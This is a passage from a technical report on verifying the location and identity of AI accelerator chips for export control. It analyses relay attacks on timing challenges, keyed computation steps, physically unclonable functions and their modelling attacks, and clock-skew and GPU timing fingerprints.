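The last row is a limit that no hardware can beat, and a cautious verifier should probably use it. A B200 already does an H100's work in less than half the time, and eight H100s sharing a large matrix product could finish it in little more than an eighth of the time one H100 needs.

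Ivanov and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend running so few passes that the detection threshold is smaller than the network delay to any outside machine. If the spread of their timings shrank in proportion to the length of the run, a 10-millisecond version would need only about 0.05 milliseconds of slack, which would hide an identical helper up to 5 kilometres away. Slack that small is possible only when the verifier is in the same machine, because a landmark has to add slack for the network.

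The converted bandwidth test, in which the chip reads 60 gigabytes fifty times, does badly on this measure. An H100 needs at least 0.9 seconds and the limit was 1 second, leaving up to 100 milliseconds to spare. A second H100 could be 10,000 kilometres away and still answer in time.

The slack may also be larger than the verifier thinks. Suppose a data centre is 100 kilometres from the landmark and network travel usually adds 3 milliseconds to its replies. Light in fibre needs only 1 millisecond for the round trip, so an operator with a better connection can gain up to 2 milliseconds. IAPS warns that operators can lease "dark fibre", unused strands in existing cables, to avoid congestion and indirect routes. It estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, and a single line could serve thousands of decoys. The operator could also delay its replies while the verifier measures the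 usual network time, then stop. It is safer for the verifier to subtract only the time light needs to travel the known distance and count everything else as slack.

### Short tasks and long tasks

The formula favours short tasks, but long tasks are better at separating kinds of hardware. A chip that is 5% slower than an H100 falls 25 milliseconds behind on a half-second task, but only half a millisecond behind on a 10-millisecond task. An ordinary server that is 44 times slower, like the one in SAGE's tests, would take 440 milliseconds on the shorter task and clearly fail. A short task can therefore show that some fast accelerator answered, but it reveals little about which kind. It also covers less of the chip, because an H100 can read only about 33 gigabytes in 10 milliseconds, well under half its memory.

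Variation in network delay makes both problems worse. If the verifier needs 5 milliseconds of slack to avoid rejecting honest chips, an identical helper can be 500 kilometres away. On a 10-millisecond task, the same slack also lets a chip pass if it takes 50% longer than it should.

Repeating a short task helps the verifier, because congestion can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. Among 100 replies, the fastest will probably have met very little congestion, so the verifier can set a tight limit and require only that some of the replies meet it. Retries do not help a relay if the limit is shorter than its signal's travel time at the speed of light plus its helper's computing time, although they did help the impostor under the bell-shaped delays considered earlier.

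In the bandwidth test, the landmark could likewise send a new seed for each of the fifty sweeps and time each sweep separately, rather than timing them all together. One sweep takes about 18 milliseconds, so even a helper that computed instantly could be no more than 1,800 kilometres away, plus 100 kilometres for each millisecond of slack. If the round trip to the landmark takes 5 milliseconds, the fifty rounds would take only about 1.2 seconds instead of 0.9. A sweep of server memory would still take about 200 milliseconds.

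### A relay that loses by 325 nanoseconds

The closest precedent involves much shorter distances. Li, McCune and Perrig (2011), in *VIPER*, wanted a computer's main processor to check the software inside its own network card. A hacked card has an obvious way to cheat, since it can forward the challenge over the network to a faster machine. Li and colleagues call this a proxy attack. They assumed that the helper needs no time at all to compute, which leaves only the communication to expose it:

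relay's delay = time to send + time to receive − time the honest card needs

To keep the last term small, they cut the checksum into pieces of 48 instructions, each of which took the card 827 nanoseconds. The smallest usable packet on the network is 72 bytes, and sending one in each direction at a gigabit per second takes 1,152 nanoseconds. Even a perfect relay would therefore be 325 nanoseconds late. Over 200 trials, the honest exchange took 2,202 nanoseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so a delay of 325 nanoseconds would be easy to detect. The relay they built, over a direct cable to a second computer, took 43.7 microseconds, about 20 times as long as an honest exchange.

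Li and colleagues also made the relay carry more data. The checksum has 26 running values, and the card returns only one of them. The processor chooses which one by sending its next random number just before the answer is due. The choice can't reach the helper in time, so the helper has to send back every value that might be needed.

A verifier of accelerators could borrow this. Suppose a task leaves 60 gigabytes of newly computed data in the chip's memory. As soon as the commitment arrives, the verifier requests a few random pieces of that data and allows only about a millisecond beyond the network time. A genuine chip can read them from its memory. A decoy must either fetch them from the distant helper, which adds another trip, or already have received all 60 gigabytes, which takes 48 seconds over a 10-gigabit link and more than a second at 400 gigabits. The pieces have to depend on the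 whole task. Rows of a plain matrix product would not work, because a server near the landmark could compute one row from the seed in perhaps a hundredth of a second, and a few rows in not much more.

VIPER worked because the verifier was on the same circuit board as the card and trusted its own operating system. The timing margin was 325 nanoseconds, long enough for light in fibre to go only about 33 metres and back, and any internet connection would add far more delay than that. A faster version of the protocol gave up the strict guarantee because its 96 instructions per challenge take longer than the theoretical best relay, although far less time than the relay Li and colleagues built. They considered this a minor limitation because they expected attackers on the internet, at least a millisecond away. But a smuggler who owns the machine and the cables around it could relay challenges over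 a much shorter distance.

### Memory that has to be nearby

Cryptographers who work on secure erasure, Perito and Tsudik's method of clearing malware from small devices, have gone furthest in combining a hardware test with a distance bound. Perito and Tsudik jammed the radio signals of everything nearby so that other machines couldn't help the device. Proofs of space also normally assume that a cheater gets no outside help while answering queries.

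*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) replaced jamming with a minimum distance. The attacker may read, block and forge any message but must stay at least δ away from the verifier. If δ is zero, no protocol can work, because the attacker can be where the device is and answer for it. Trujillo-Rasua proved that a secure protocol exists for any δ greater than zero. The proof treats messages as indivisible symbols and does not give the attacker's chance of success. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) later identified an attack that the proof had missed, in which the device gradually discards data it no longer needs to answer later questions.

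Their own protocols come with a number. In the simplest one:

1. The verifier fills the device's memory with m random blocks of w bits each.
2. It asks for one block, chosen at random, and times the reply.
3. It repeats step 2 for r rounds and accepts if every block is correct and every reply is fast enough.

The distant attacker has unlimited computing power and can change what the device stores before each round. It can't act between a question and its answer, because it is too far away. Bursuc and colleagues proved that if the device uses only M bits of memory, it passes with probability at most about

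(1 − (mw − M − m − w) / mw)^r

plus a term that is negligible for blocks of a few hundred bits. The fraction is roughly the share of the memory that is missing. For 60 gigabytes in 256-bit blocks, a card that lacks a tenth of the memory passes 71 rounds less than once in 1,000 tries. The number of rounds depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the memory, so the result carries over well from tiny devices to large ones. Two further protocols grow the data from a seed, using graphs like those in proofs of space, and their proofs treat the hash function as perfectly random.

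In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran all three protocols on microcontrollers, with the verifier a metre away over Bluetooth. With 71 rounds, erasing 8 kilobytes took between 7 and 30 seconds on the fastest device. In the quickest case, nearly all of that time went on communication, at about 93 milliseconds per round. Light in fibre could travel to a helper 9,300 kilometres away and back in that time. The experiment shows that the protocols run on cheap devices, but it does not show that they exclude a distant helper in practice, and the researchers did not try a relay.

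For accelerators, the proof shows where the data is but not what hardware holds it, because looking up single blocks does not test for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Adding a sweep of the whole dataset to each timed round would test for HBM, but it would loosen the distance bound by up to 1,800 kilometres.

### One chip for many keys

If the relay is only as long as the cable between two racks, no time limit will expose it. In case D, the operator passes every challenge to the one chip it has kept. Li and colleagues faced the same problem inside a single computer, where a fast component could answer for a slow one. They checked the fastest component first and kept it busy with the checking program until they had checked all the others. SAGE does the same with several GPUs in one machine.

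If the chips are identical, the verifier can't start with the fastest one, so it has to keep them all busy at once. If each task fully occupies a chip for time C, one chip needs 2C to do two tasks. A time limit L below 2C therefore forces the operator to have one equally fast chip for each key the verifier challenges. A faster chip can still do the tasks for several keys, as a B200 can for two H100s.

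The challenges don't have to arrive at the same moment. If the second arrives a time g after the first, one chip can answer both only if 2C ≤ g + L. In the bandwidth test, where C is 0.9 seconds and L is 1 second, any gap shorter than 0.8 seconds is safe. For a 10-millisecond task with 2.3 milliseconds of slack, the gap has to stay below 7.7 milliseconds. Long tasks are easier to synchronise but worse at exposing a relay.

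The number of keys challenged at once matters more. An operator with 100 keys and 50 chips can see which keys the verifier has challenged and assign a free chip to each, so it fails only if the verifier challenges more than 50 keys at once. To detect a single missing chip, the verifier has to challenge all 100 keys together. Challenging a smaller random group won't reveal the missing chip unless each chip also has to keep a separate dataset in memory between challenges.

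Challenging one building is not enough, because an idle chip at another site can help a decoy pass if it is within relay distance, which is up to 10,000 kilometres for the bandwidth test. The verifier would have to challenge all of the operator's sites within that distance at the same time. Even that would not cover chips the operator rents from somebody else for an hour.

Filecoin's designers sorted cheating into three kinds that closely match these. In a Sybil attack, a provider stores one copy of a file and claims payment for several under different identities, which is case D. In an outsourcing attack, it fetches the data from another provider when a challenge arrives, much as the decoy in case B fetches an answer. In a generation attack, it rebuilds the data from a short program, like a card with too little memory that regenerates its dataset from the seed. To defend against these attacks,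 Filecoin makes each provider scramble every copy differently, using a process too slow to redo before the deadline.

This works without any distance bound because Filecoin doesn't require the data to be in a particular place. A provider that keeps its scrambled copy on a machine in another country has still stored it and should be paid. Providers have half an hour to submit their regular proofs. A verifier of AI chips can also use separate data for each key, but its deadline must be too short for a signal to cross the world.

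### How near is near enough?

The maximum task length depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden location. The table assumes 2.3 milliseconds of slack and gives the longest task that rules out a relay over each distance. The first three distances come from IAPS's examples of cities close to a border.

| Distance the relay has to cover | Longest task if the helper is a B200 doing an H100's work | Longest task for any helper |
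|---|---|---|
| 100 km (Gdansk to Kaliningrad) | None | None |
| 300 km (Singapore to Kuala Lumpur) | 1.2 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 600 km (Seoul to Qingdao) | 6.5 ms | 3.7 ms |
| 10,000 km (a little less than Chicago to Beijing) | 173 ms | 98 ms |

In Chicago, a verifier worried about China could use a task lasting nearly a tenth of a second, long enough for an H100 to read 60 gigabytes five times. In Seoul, the task could last 3.7 milliseconds, long enough to read about 12 gigabytes. In Gdansk, an identical chip across the border could pass a task of any length, because the timing slack alone is enough to conceal the delay from a relay over 230 kilometres.

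Moving the landmark closer would reduce the slack. A trusted machine inside the data centre might need only a few hundredths of a millisecond of slack, which would cut the hidden distance to a few kilometres. However, IAPS points out that landmarks within an adversary's reach are easier to take over, and a machine in the operator's own building would be among the most exposed.

An equivalent accelerator close to the landmark will pass, however small the slack is. An operator could send the registered H100 abroad and use an unregistered H100 in the next rack to answer the challenge. The verifier's only mistake would be about which chip answered, since the class, number and location of the accelerators would all match its records.

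## Can the key be tied to the computation so that no other chip can answer?

An unregistered H100 near the landmark can pass a timed test because nothing in the task depends on which chip does the arithmetic. Only the registered chip has its device key, so a designer could try to make the computation itself require that key, so that an accelerator without it can't finish.

### Where to use the key

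In the simplest design, the chip signs a hash of its finished answer. This doesn't tie the key to the computation, because the task depends only on the seed, so any accelerator can produce the answer that the key then signs.

A keyed seed brings the key in at the start. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip computes

seed = F_K(random number)

where F_K is a function that nobody can compute without the key K. No accelerator can start until the key has been at work. This also stops two registered chips from sharing an answer, even if the verifier broadcasts the same number to both. But the seed is only a few bytes long, and once the operator has it, any accelerator can do the rest without the key.

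Keyed steps use the key throughout. The designer divides the task into m steps, and the chip hashes its results after each one. If h_i is the hash after step i, then

seed_(i+1) = F_K(h_i)

The accelerator needs a seed from the key to start each step, and the key can supply the next seed only after the accelerator finishes. This would be easy to add to the converted bandwidth test, where the Merkle root of each sweep already sets q for the next. The chip would pass the root through F_K first.

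### A hundred round trips

Suppose the key has stayed near the landmark but the accelerator is 2,600 kilometres away. A message in fibre takes 26 milliseconds to get there and back. With a signed answer or a keyed seed, the operator needs one round trip, and 26 milliseconds is easy to hide in a loose time limit. With 100 keyed steps it needs 100 round trips, one after another:

100 × 26 ms = 2.6 seconds

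The bandwidth test has a limit of 1 second, so even a helper that computed instantly would fail. The time to spare in the relay formula, s + aC, now has to cover m round trips instead of one, so the distance d between key and helper must satisfy

d ≤ 100 × (s + aC) / m

in kilometres. With a computing time C of 900 milliseconds and slack s of 100, an identical helper could be 10,000 kilometres from the key in the original test, but only 100 kilometres away with 100 keyed steps. A helper that needed no time at all could be 1,000 kilometres away.

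The output of F_K must be long enough, say 128 bits, that the operator can't prepare for every possible value. If it were only one bit, two distant accelerators could each continue with one of the possible values while they waited for the real one. Each hash must also depend on all the work in its step, or the operator could query the key before the work was done.

The verifier has to check the key's outputs too. If F_K is a signature, the verifier can check them with the public key and then open random parts of the computation as before. However, the verifier cannot sign, so it can no longer prepare the answer in advance on a trusted accelerator. A secret shared between the chip and the verifier would solve this, but attackers could then also steal keys from the verifier's database.

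A hundred steps add little delay when the key and the accelerator are close together. If they are in adjacent racks, a round trip might take 10 microseconds, so a hundred round trips would delay the operator's answer by only a millisecond.

### A copied key can travel

All this assumes that the key stays near the landmark. An operator who has extracted the key can put a copy in a computer beside the distant accelerator. The hundred calls then go over a short cable, and the decoy near the landmark only has to forward the challenge and return the finished answer. That adds one round trip, 26 milliseconds in this example, however many steps the task has.

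Keyed steps therefore address case C, in which the key is still locked in its security part, but not case B, in which the operator has a copy. They also do not help in case D if the keys are copies, because a hundred copies can be kept beside one accelerator. Even in case C, the steps only require the key and the accelerator to be together, not in a particular place, so the operator could send the locked part abroad to join the accelerator, which again reduces the problem to one relay.

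They can even make case B easier if the chip's security processor is slow. Suppose it takes 10 milliseconds per call, while a server with a copy of the key takes 1. Over 100 calls the copy saves 0.9 seconds, enough to hide a relay to anywhere on earth, whereas with a single signature it would save 9 milliseconds.

### Replacing the key with a physical function

An operator can copy a key because it is a number. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose outputs depend on tiny manufacturing differences that even its maker cannot reproduce, so two chips with the same design return different outputs for the same input. Designers build a PUF to produce these distinct outputs, whereas a passive hardware fingerprint relies on differences already present in an ordinary chip.

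Schulz, Wachsmann and Sadeghi (2011), in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions*, put a PUF inside a checksum loop like the one in SWATT. On each pass, the PUF takes the current checksum as its input, and its output helps decide which part of memory the next pass reads. A cheat who wants to run the checksum on a faster machine has to consult the original device's PUF on every pass. Schulz and colleagues assumed that the faster machine computes instantly, so that the cheat loses only the time spent sending data:

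extra time = k × (bits sent + bits returned) / link speed

where k is the number of passes. Their example is a small wireless sensor, which needs 2.87 seconds for 40,000 passes. The cheat has to transfer 180 bits per pass, or 7.2 million bits in all, and the sensor's two links together carry about 365 kilobits per second. That takes more than 19 seconds. This is a calculation, since they had not yet built a prototype.

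The same argument fails for a data centre, where a 10-gigabit connection carries 7.2 million bits in less than a millisecond. There, the delay must come from each message's travel time, which the formula leaves out. At 26 milliseconds per pass, 40,000 passes delay the cheat by 17 minutes. Even between neighbouring racks, at 10 microseconds per pass, the delay is 0.4 seconds, which a verifier could detect over the internet.

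*PUFatt* (Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2014) builds the PUF from parts that a processor already has. It gives the same addition to two of the processor's identical integer arithmetic units at the same moment, and small added circuits record which unit finishes each bit first. The program queries the PUF by switching to a special mode and running an ordinary add instruction. An operator can't easily separate this PUF from the processor, because it uses the processor's own arithmetic units. Overclocking doesn't help either, because if the clock runs too fast, the circuits record the bits before they are ready and the outputs are wrong.

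In simulations with a million inputs, the 32-bit outputs of different chips differed in 36% of their bits, or 45% after a mixing step, compared with an ideal of 50%. Repeated outputs of one chip differed in 11% of their bits, so the chip needs error correction. Kong and colleagues calculate that, with error correction, an honest device would fail the PUF check about 1.5 times in 10 million. If that is the rate per query, a run of 40,000 queries would fail about 0.6% of the time.

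Their hardware results are weaker. They built a 16-bit version on two boards with reprogrammable chips, on which it is hard to make two signal paths equally long. Before mixing, the outputs of the two boards differed by 3.0 bits on average, and repeated outputs of the same board differed by 2.9. Mixing raised the difference between boards to 41%, but it also multiplies errors, so they have to be corrected before mixing. A correction strong enough to remove 2.9 bits of noise would probably also remove much of the 3.0-bit difference, and one board could then pass for the other. Kong and colleagues also did not test whether a cheat could delegate the checksum. They argue that a cheat can't, assuming the device's outside links are much slower than the link to its PUF.

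### Learning to imitate a PUF

Nobody needs to manufacture a second PUF if software can predict the outputs of the first. The standard example is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race through a series of stages. Each input bit decides whether the two paths cross at that stage, and the output bit records which signal wins. The delays simply add up, so the output is

r = sign(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_k x_k)

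where the x values follow from the input and the w values are the chip's own delay differences. An attacker who has seen enough inputs and outputs can work out the w values with ordinary statistics.

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, trained a model to predict the outputs of a simulated PUF with 64 stages, using a desktop computer that cost less than 1,000 euros. After 0.6 seconds of training on 18,050 input-output pairs, the model predicted 99.9% of outputs correctly. One run of Schulz and colleagues' checksum makes 40,000 queries, so it could supply all the pairs the attacker needs.

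Designers responded by combining several arbiter PUFs with exclusive-or. The attack still reached 99% accuracy, but took much longer:

| Arbiter PUFs combined | Pairs needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,000 | 3.7 minutes |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours |

PUFatt mixes eight raw bits into each output bit, which was more than these attacks could handle. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine machine learning with power or timing measurements, and their prototype did not include the known countermeasures. Attacks have also improved. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* reported breaking several designs, both in simulation and on real chips, with a tenth of the challenge-response pairs that earlier attacks needed.

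New PUF designs have not lasted long. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists one introduced in 2018 and broken in 2020, and another introduced in 2020 and broken in 2024. Many of the broken designs had passed the usual tests of randomness. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) points out that a huge number of possible inputs doesn't guarantee security either. *Unified Framework* proposes a way to calculate how well any attacker could predict a given design's responses, which would at least replace the practice of calling a PUF secure until someone breaks it.

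If a program on the accelerator can query the PUF, a smuggler can collect challenge-response pairs by running their own program, as often as they like. Rührmair and colleagues note that a one-way hash over the PUF's outputs blocks their attack, unless the attacker can probe the signals between the PUF and the hash. A smuggler with the chip on a bench might manage that. Schulz and colleagues mention a keyed hash with a hard-wired key as a simpler alternative to the PUF. Nobody can learn to imitate a good keyed hash from its outputs, but the smuggler might be able to extract the key, so the designer has to weigh that risk against the risk of someone imitating the PUF.

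The verifier also needs to know the right outputs, and Schulz and colleagues give two ways to get them. In the first, the manufacturer measures the PUF's internal delays to build a model of it, then permanently disables the measuring circuit. The model predicts every output, so anyone who steals it has in effect copied the PUF. In the second, the manufacturer runs complete challenges before the device ships and stores only the final answers. For a one-second test, 1,000 runs would take 17 minutes at the factory and cover almost three years of daily tests.

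### When the registered chip is the helper

A perfect PUF would stop one accelerator from answering for many keys, and would stop a different accelerator from answering in place of the registered one. It would not stop a relay to the registered chip after that chip has been taken abroad, because the PUF moves with the chip. The table shows how many round trips the operator needs under each design.

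| Design | Locked key near the landmark, accelerator abroad | Copied key beside an accelerator abroad | Registered chip abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keyed seed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 keyed steps | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 steps through a PUF | 100 | Only possible with a model of the PUF | 1 |

The last column is the same for every design, so only a limit short enough to expose a single relay can exclude that case.

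### Puzzles that let the helper steal

Cryptocurrency designers have tried to use financial incentives to discourage delegation. Bitcoin miners compete to solve a hash puzzle, and most join pools, whose organisers hand out the work and share the reward. Some customers pay a hosting company to mine for them. Both arrangements concentrate control of the network, and a single pool once had more than half of the network's computing power. *Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles to Discourage Bitcoin Mining Coalitions* (Miller, Shi and colleagues, 2015) presents puzzles designed to make such arrangements risky.

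In their basic puzzle, the miner first builds a Merkle tree over many secret values. Each attempt uses a few of these values, chosen unpredictably, so a helper who makes most of the attempts needs most of the secrets. The same secrets authorise payment of the reward, so a helper who finds a solution can take the reward instead of passing it to the miner. A stronger version also hides which helper found the solution, so the miner can't punish the thief. *Strongly Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles in Blockchain* (2023) found that no existing proposal could provide this stronger protection in practice.

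The threat works only if the customer and the helper are different people. A smuggler who owns both the decoy and the distant H100 has nobody to fear, and the standard defence against terrorist fraud fails for much the same reason. There is also no reward to steal, because the operator gains only a passed test.

A regulator could require a deposit for each chip and let anyone who proves they have the chip's key claim the deposit. An operator would then hesitate to put copied keys on rented accelerators, and an employee with access to the copies could use them to claim the deposits. This might deter some operators, but not one who trusts the few people involved. It also wouldn't deter an operator who uses a rented chip only to compute the answer and signs it elsewhere, because the rented chip never needs the key.

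### What an accelerator would need

Keyed steps require the computation to access the key quickly and often. In the documented procedure, requests for a signature come from the host. According to Intel (2026), whose attestation service covers the H100 and B200, a program on the host sends a random 32-byte number with its request for evidence, and NVIDIA's driver on the same server supplies the evidence.

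A Merkle root is also 32 bytes long, so a verifier could probably build a rough version of keyed steps on existing chips. After each sweep, the host would submit the root in place of the random number and use the signed reply to set the next seed. But the host could equally submit a root that another card had computed. The scheme would therefore tie the key to the server or its neighbours, but could not show that the key and the tensor cores are on the same chip.

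It is also unclear how fast an accelerator could sign, because NVIDIA and Intel do not seem to publish how long a signed report takes. The TPMs that Parno considered needed at least half a second per signature, so 100 calls would take at least 50 seconds. Schulz and colleagues had a similar problem, because their checksum needed 14,000 outputs per second and a PUF might produce only 200. They proposed having two PUFs take turns reseeding a much faster hardware function, once every 35 passes. An accelerator could use its device key in the same way, if software could not read the fast function's temporary secret. Otherwise the operator could send the secret to the helper and avoid further round trips until the next reseeding.

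A firmware update might connect the key to the computation inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Part II* of a report on building verification into AI hardware that NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU. One of them communicates with the host's driver and has access to the whole GPU, including the memory controllers. New firmware might let this processor fetch each root from the chip's own memory and write back the next seed. To stop the host from planting another card's root there, the processor could also read random parts of the 60-gigabyte dataset and include them in the input to F_K. The operator would then have to keep the dataset in the same chip as the key.

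Only NVIDIA could issue such an update, because the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack on this kind of protection, in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature. If the attack worked, the operator could install firmware that skipped the memory reads and signed whatever it received.

A fast keyed function next to the arithmetic units, or a PUF made from them, would need new silicon. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a hardware change to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes putting a small verification chip underneath the HBM stacks, where it could observe memory traffic without relying on the main chip. If the device key were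 on that verification chip, the memory traffic from a bandwidth challenge would have to pass by it.

Adding a separate security part to existing accelerators would be quicker, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find it easier to detach (case C). They suggest a sealed enclosure with a built-in PUF, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. This would protect against both separation and copying as long as the enclosure held, but the operator could still ship the unopened enclosure abroad.

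## Can physical timing tell one chip from another of the same model?

Even without a PUF, accelerators of the same model differ slightly, and Sinha and colleagues found that the slow ones tended to stay slow from one run to the next. A single speed is a poor identifier because thousands of chips in a large fleet would share it. A hardware fingerprint combines many small differences between chips into a pattern that, ideally, only one chip produces.

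### Clock drift

The oldest remote fingerprint of this kind comes from a computer's clock, which is paced by a quartz crystal. No two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate. Kohno, Broido and Claffy, in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (2005), measured the resulting error, called clock skew, over the internet. A skew of one part per million (ppm) means the clock gains a microsecond every second, or about 0.09 seconds a day.

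Many computers put a timestamp in each packet they send. Suppose packet i carries the timestamp T_i, in seconds, and arrives at time t_i by the measurer's own clock. Since the first packet, the remote clock appears to have gained

y_i = (T_i − T_1) − (t_i − t_1)

If every packet took equally long to arrive, these points would lie on a straight line, and its slope would be the skew. Congestion makes some packets late, which moves their points down but never up. Kohno and colleagues therefore fitted the line that stays above all the points while lying as close to them as possible.

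Kohno and colleagues measured 69 apparently identical PCs in a university laboratory for 38 days. The PCs' clock skews ranged from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm, while a given PC's highest and lowest daily estimates differed by only 0.71 ppm on average. A laptop gave nearly the same result from several places and kinds of connection. The method also exposed 200 simulated computers running on one machine, because their clocks all drifted together. That resembles case D, in which one chip answers for many keys. However, after they told the simulator's author about this, the next version gave each simulated computer its own random skew.

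Kohno and colleagues estimated that clock skew carries only about six bits of information, enough to sort computers into 64 equal groups, and warned that their techniques "do not provide unique serial numbers". In a fleet of a million, each group would have more than 15,000 members. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* (Polčák and Franková, 2014) reports measurable skews for 646 computers on a university network. Of these, 223 had skews within 1 ppm of zero, probably because they were correcting their clocks against internet time servers, and the method could not tell them apart.

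Measuring the skew precisely also takes time. Polčák and Franková, in *Clock-Skew-Based Computer Identification* (2015), showed that the error in the estimate is

Δε / Δt

where Δt is the time between the two packets that fix the line and Δε is the difference in their delays. If the delays differ by a millisecond, the packets have to be 1,000 seconds apart to bring the error down to 1 ppm. On a quiet laboratory network, 97% of measurements from ordinary packet timestamps settled to within 1 ppm in a minute.

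Temperature also changes the skew. In *Hot or Not* (2006), Murdoch recorded a change of about 0.15 ppm in one PC as the room temperature varied by roughly half a degree. This is small compared with the differences between machines, but Murdoch could detect it remotely. The paper proposed using it to find hidden servers on the Tor anonymity network by making them work hard enough to warm up.

An operator can also fake a skew. Polčák and Franková made one laboratory computer reproduce another's skew. They concluded that a quick check could not tell the two apart but that long observation might, because the two clocks would react differently to temperature. Arackaparambil, Bratus and colleagues (2010), in *On the Reliability of Wireless Fingerprinting using Clock Skews*, did the same with wireless access points and proposed a more reliable measurement.

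A more basic problem for a verifier of AI chips is that the timestamps come from the host computer, so the skew would stay the same if the operator removed the accelerator and left the server running.

### Timing the parts of a GPU

The execution units that do a GPU's arithmetic also differ slightly in speed. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page could measure these differences and use them to track visitors.

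1. The page tells the GPU to draw several points at once. The graphics software tends to assign each point to the same execution unit every time.
2. For one chosen point, the GPU has to do a slow calculation. The other points need almost no work, so the total drawing time depends on the unit that handles the chosen one.
3. The page repeats this for other points, or for combinations of points, and records all the times. This list is the fingerprint.

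Laor and colleagues tested 88 devices in sets of the same type. For each set, they trained a program on labelled fingerprints, then used it to identify which device had produced a new fingerprint. The table gives their most accurate timing method for each of five sets.

| GPU | Devices | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GTX 1650 | 10 | 95.8% | 10% |
| Intel HD Graphics 2500 | 10 | 93.0% | 10% |
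| Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Intel UHD Graphics 630 | 15 | 55.5% | 6.7% |
| Apple M1 | 4 | 73.1% | 25% |

To check that the difference was in the GPU, the researchers swapped the hard drives of two PCs. The program still identified each PC by its processor, which contained the GPU. When they swapped the processors instead, the identification moved with the processors.

The fingerprints were less reliable when conditions changed. Accuracy on the HD Graphics 2500 set fell to 50.3% after the computers restarted. Some devices kept a stable fingerprint, but others had fingerprints that changed noticeably with each restart. A program trained on one version of the Chrome browser was about 90% accurate on that version and closely related ones, but only about 60% accurate on the next major version. Training on several versions restored accuracy to about 90%.

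They also collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In a test with about 2,000 of these devices, the program picked the right one 5.4% of the time when it had one short session of measurements from each, and 9.2% of the time when it had ten. Guessing would be right 0.05% of the time, so the fingerprints can help track people when combined with other clues, but they are far too weak to identify a chip by themselves.

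A web page has very limited access to a GPU, but a verifier could ask for more access. In a prototype with a more direct programming interface, Laor and colleagues had all the execution units race to acquire a lock and recorded the order in which they got it. This identified the HD Graphics 2500 devices 98% of the time and took 150 milliseconds, compared with about 8 seconds for the drawing method.

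### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel apply a similar race to data-centre GPUs. They propose that the verifier recognise a chip by its fingerprints instead of by its device key. The manufacturer or regulator would record each chip's fingerprints before sale. Later, a landmark would send the chip a request to reproduce one, time the reply, and compare the result with the record.

If each chip had just one fingerprint, the operator could store it and send the chip away. Tee and Happel therefore make the fingerprint depend on a seed. In each round of their test, the seed selects one thread in each of the GPU's multiprocessors and sets how long that thread waits. Each thread then adds one to a shared counter and notes the value it found there, which shows its place in the queue. Small differences within the chip affect who gets there first. The fingerprint is the list of places from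 every multiprocessor and every round, and the distance between two fingerprints A and B is

|A_1 − B_1| + |A_2 − B_2| + … + |A_n − B_n|

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the test on each chip ten times with each of two seeds. Each of the 480 runs took about 2.9 seconds. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registration record and the other two as later checks, and they averaged the results over the possible splits. The registered fingerprint closest to that of a check run belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), compared with about 4% for guessing. When they took the better match of two check runs, it was always the right chip, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

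This is much better evidence for a verifier than the browser experiments, because it comes from 24 chips of a model that export rules cover. In another test, with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, the same chip produced clearly different fingerprints for different seeds. But Tee and Happel did not test whether the fingerprints stay the same after a restart, transport or a change in temperature.

### Latency maps

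Another fingerprint is how long each multiprocessor takes to fetch data. Some have a longer path to a given part of the memory system than others, so a table of these delays forms a map of the chip. Alpay and Alpay measured such maps on five rented GPUs. Their program has one multiprocessor at a time read a chain of memory addresses, where each read must finish before the next can start, and counts the clock cycles.

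The maps barely changed over six hours at full load on an RTX 5090 gaming card. A multiprocessor's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and the correlation with the first map never fell below 0.9997. The test covered only one card for one working day, so it provides little evidence about stability over years of use.

Alpay and Alpay also report separating two chips with 100% accuracy. The chips were an RTX 5090, with 170 multiprocessors, and an RTX PRO 6000, with 188, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting multiprocessors. Alpay and Alpay removed differences in average speed before comparing the maps. They acknowledge, however, that a test on two different products cannot show that the method separates two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that.

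*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40s, data-centre cards of the same model. Their average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their delay maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the cards apart every time. The maps typically differed by about 12 cycles, while the measurement noise was 0.006 cycles.

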